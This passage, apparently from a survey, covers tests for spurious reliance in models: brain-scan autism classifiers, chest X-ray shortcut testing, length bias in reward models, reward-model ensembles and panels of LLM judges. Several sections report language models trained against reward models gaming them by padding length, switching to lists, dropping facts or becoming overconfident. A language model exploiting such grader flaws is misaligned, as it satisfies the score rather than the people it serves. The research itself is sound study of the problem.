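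Spisak applied the test to models that predict a diagnosis of autism from brain scans of 866 people, collected at many imaging centres. The attributes were the centre and how much the person moved in the scanner. He also tried cleaning the data with feature regression, which subtracts from each feature the part that the attribute predicts, and with COMBAT, which adjusts for differences between batches. The third column of the table, which is not from the paper, is the R² between predictions and outcome multiplied by the R² between outcome and attribute. When the outcome has two values, this product is the R² between predictions and attribute that would be expected under the null hypothesis, before chance variation.

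| Attribute and cleaning method | R² of predictions with attribute | Expected from the diagnosis alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, none | 0.169 | 0.002 | < 0.0001 |
| Centre, feature regression | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Centre, COMBAT | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Motion, none | 0.111 | 0.004 | < 0.0001 |
| Motion, feature regression | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.51 |
| Motion, COMBAT | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.59 |

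Without cleaning, the predictions were far more closely associated with centre and motion than the diagnosis can explain. COMBAT, a standard tool for removing centre effects, weakened the association with centre, but a significant association remained. Cleaning for centre raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random autistic person above a random control) from 0.71 to 0.75. Cleaning for motion lowered it slightly, to 0.69 or 0.70.

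The p-value of 1.0 is also unusual, because under the null hypothesis a value that close to 1 would be as rare as one equally close to 0. Practically every shuffled copy was more closely associated with the predictions than the real centres were. Feature regression probably removed even the association that a sound model would have through the diagnosis. It also gave a p-value of 1.0 for recording batch in Spisak's second dataset. The test does not flag this, because it counts only associations that are stronger than expected. It would also pass the earlier example model that mixes shape with the opposite of colour and has a raw correlation of zero. Replacing R² with the within-label difference as the test statistic would fix this.

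### What a rejection or a pass leaves open

Errors in the recorded outcome can make a good model fail the test. Suppose that half of all patients are ill, that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy are old, and that the recorded diagnosis is wrong for a random 10%. Among patients recorded as ill, a model that detects the illness perfectly and ignores age will call 97% of the old ones ill but only 69% of the young ones, because a larger share of the young ones are actually healthy. With enough patients, the test would reject this model. Colored MNIST avoids the problem only because its colours depend on the noisy label.

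Errors in the recorded attribute instead make reliance look weaker than it is. If a model follows colour on every image at a flip rate of 0.5, but the recorded colour is wrong for a random 20% of images, the difference within each label shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Weaker reliance could then go undetected.

A rejection does not identify the cause of the dependence either. Patients who move more in the scanner may differ in age or in the severity of their condition, and the model may respond to those differences rather than to the motion. If older patients tend to have more advanced disease, a model that uses only signs of the disease will detect it more often in them, so its predictions will depend on age even among patients with the same diagnosis.

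In 2026, *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applied Spisak's test to data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, because brain images carry so much information about age and sex. It also used his full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the attribute alone drives the model, so a small p-value is evidence that the model relies on more than the attribute. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, used permutation tests to decide which attributes to adjust for, since adjusting for every recorded one can make a model worse.

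### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Many medical models encode attributes they were not trained to predict. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, reviews work showing that sensitive attributes can often be recovered from a network's internal features. But a model can encode an attribute such as age without using it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore changed the encoding of age and checked whether fairness also changed.

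Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features. During training, a positive weight on this output pushes the features to carry more information about age, and a negative weight pushes them to carry less. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 weights. To measure how much information about age each network's features carried, they froze the features, trained a simple predictor of age on them, and took its average error. The error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network built to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average.

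To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic curve of the prediction against age among patients with the condition and another among those without. Their measure, called separation, is the average size of the two slopes, and it is zero if error rates do not rise or fall with age. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade. They conclude that shortcut learning is present if networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

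They checked this on two altered training sets, selectively dropping patients to widen the age gap between people with and without effusion in one and to remove it in the other. The table gives rank correlations, signed so that a positive value means unfairness rises with encoding.

| Condition and attribute | Age gap between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age (original data) | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
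| Effusion, age (gap widened) | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age (gap removed) | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | not applicable | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The altered datasets give the best evidence that the method works, because the correlation appears and disappears with the age gap. They also confirm that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates varied by about 1.6% per decade after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

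The acne result is less convincing. Brown and colleagues interpret it as unfairness without a shortcut, which might arise because acne looks different in older patients or because the dataset has too few of them. But its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The two correlations fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but this is weak evidence for opposite conclusions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not measure how strong a shortcut is.

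Because age can be a real cause of disease, they also had to redefine "shortcut". They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides what "considerably" means. For enlarged hearts, race clearly counted as a shortcut, since some networks that encoded it less were fairer and equally accurate. For effusion, encoding age less made the networks slightly fairer but also less accurate, so whether age counts as a shortcut depends on how much accuracy the user would give up.

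Even with this definition, the method cannot distinguish reliance on age from reliance on traits that go with it, such as bone density, because removing age from the features removes those traits too. The method evaluates a training set-up, using 125 networks, so a hospital that has bought a single finished model cannot apply it. It also needs a recorded attribute and enough patients in each group to estimate fairness reliably.

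### Reward models and the length of an answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to select answers or to train the language model further. Longer answers often score higher. Length is easy to measure but hard to change on its own, since adding words usually adds content, and some questions need a long answer.

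*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, measured the relationship between reward and length directly. Across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the correlation was 0.31. The preferred answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was preferred for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems right for these data, but the raw correlation also reflects any tendency of longer answers to be better.

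Pooling answers to different prompts can also produce a misleading correlation between score and length. The usual training objective depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add any constant to all its scores for one prompt and fit the data equally well. If those constants happen to be high for prompts that tend to get long answers, the pooled correlation will be positive even if length has no effect on the scores of answers to the same prompt.

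Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness by experiment in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics question in a set, they obtained an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given. All five reward models they tested failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa chose at chance between the answers of normal length and favoured the correct answer mainly when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

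The raw correlation would have hidden this overcorrection. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, among those that penalize wordiness when correctness is held fixed. On a general benchmark, however, its reward had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, from which a tester would conclude that it favours long answers. The two results come from different datasets, so they do not strictly contradict each other, and longer answers may simply be better on the benchmark. The experiment also has a weakness, because a language model wrote the longer versions, and padding a correct solution may make it worse in ways that a reward model should penalize.

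Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation was much smaller. Its average size across the five reward models was 0.10 on general prompts and 0.076 on mathematics questions. Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal features that separates wordy from concise correct answers. Removing it reduced the within-prompt correlations to 0.04 and 0.007. With the length signal removed, the highest-scoring of the 64 answers to a mathematics question was correct 62.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 62.1% before.

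### Removing length from one dataset

A lower correlation after such a correction does not show that the correction worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance on length as its coefficient in a linear regression of the reward on length and other measured features, such as expressed confidence. A common correction subtracts this coefficient times the length from the reward. Repeating the regression on the same data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero, so a check on that data always passes. But a language model trained against the corrected reward produces different answers, in which length, confidence and quality are correlated differently.

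They demonstrated the effect by training a small language model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens (word fragments). The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but held steady on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

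Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the original data can distinguish between a successful correction, a shift to another spurious feature, and an overcorrection that lowers true quality. This is because the data come from only one environment, and it holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough reported evidence to establish success. They recommend also testing on the answers that a model gives after optimization, starting from at least two different language models, and tracking several features besides length. These tests still cover only features that someone has thought to measure.

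### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with language models that are small by present standards. They trained five copies of the T5 network from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. They compared five-member pretrain ensembles, in which each member started from a different copy, with five-member finetune ensembles, in which all members started from the same copy.

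The ensembles did improve results. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the other reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model as judge, and ensembles again did better than single reward models.

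They then looked for mistakes that averaging did not correct, by training language models against single members and against the pretrain ensemble:

- On summaries, every member and the ensemble produced much longer outputs. With the ensemble, the length doubled, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
- On dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half, for three of the five members and for the ensemble.
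- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Averaging dilutes features that only some members use, but here the members shared the preference for length. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement, which does not help because members that are wrong in the same way do not disagree. They suggest that training moves the outputs far from the preference data, and that all the members extrapolate in the same direction on such outputs. A check on the original data would have found only a slight preference for length.

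Their experiment does not show where the shared preference comes from. All members learned from the same human judgements, which slightly favoured longer summaries, and some of that preference may be legitimate because a longer summary can cover more. Changing the random seed changes neither the judgements nor the network design. Members of later ensembles tend to share even more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the members have one common network with separate final layers, or differ only in small added components. These versions need less compute to run, but the weaker results of finetune ensembles suggest that the members' errors will overlap more.

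### Panels of model judges

Developers now often ask language models to judge answers directly, and combine several judges by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports accuracy for nine such judges, from seven model families, and for their panel. On 1,000 items per dataset, the judges decided how two sentences relate or which of two explanations is more plausible. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

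| Dataset | Mean correlation between judges' errors | Equivalent independent judges | Best single judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The third column is the number of judges divided by 1 + 8 × the mean correlation, the same quantity that determines how much averaging amplifies a correlation. On MNLI the panel was still about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, and a user who does not know which judge is best may reasonably prefer the panel. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

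Later studies also found that judges' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, an apparently significant difference was no longer significant after they accounted for the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident mistakes by one judge and found that the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of them. No jury was clearly better than the best single judge on any of the paper's seven sets of items.

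*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) comes closest to measuring reliance on length in individual judges. It adds a fixed, harmless padding text, which is a cleaner test than a rewrite because it changes length without adding content. The measured bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the strongest. The paper's model of voting explains why juries of near-identical judges gain so little. The chance that a judge is right varies from item to item, and when errors are highly correlated, it is close to 0 or 1 on almost every item, so a vote returns the answer that any one member would have given. The error correlation was at least 0.94 for juries drawn from a single small model, and mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent.

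Judges can make the same errors without relying on the same spurious attribute. The same items may be hard for all the judges, though on MNLI differences in difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained less than 14% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. The recorded answer may also be wrong, and the unanimous judges right. Kohli's data contain one hint of a common cause: when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", a label that is correct for only 16.5% of the items. To attribute this to a particular cue, such as a negation word, a tester would have to record which items contain the cue and make the within-label comparison for each judge and for the panel.
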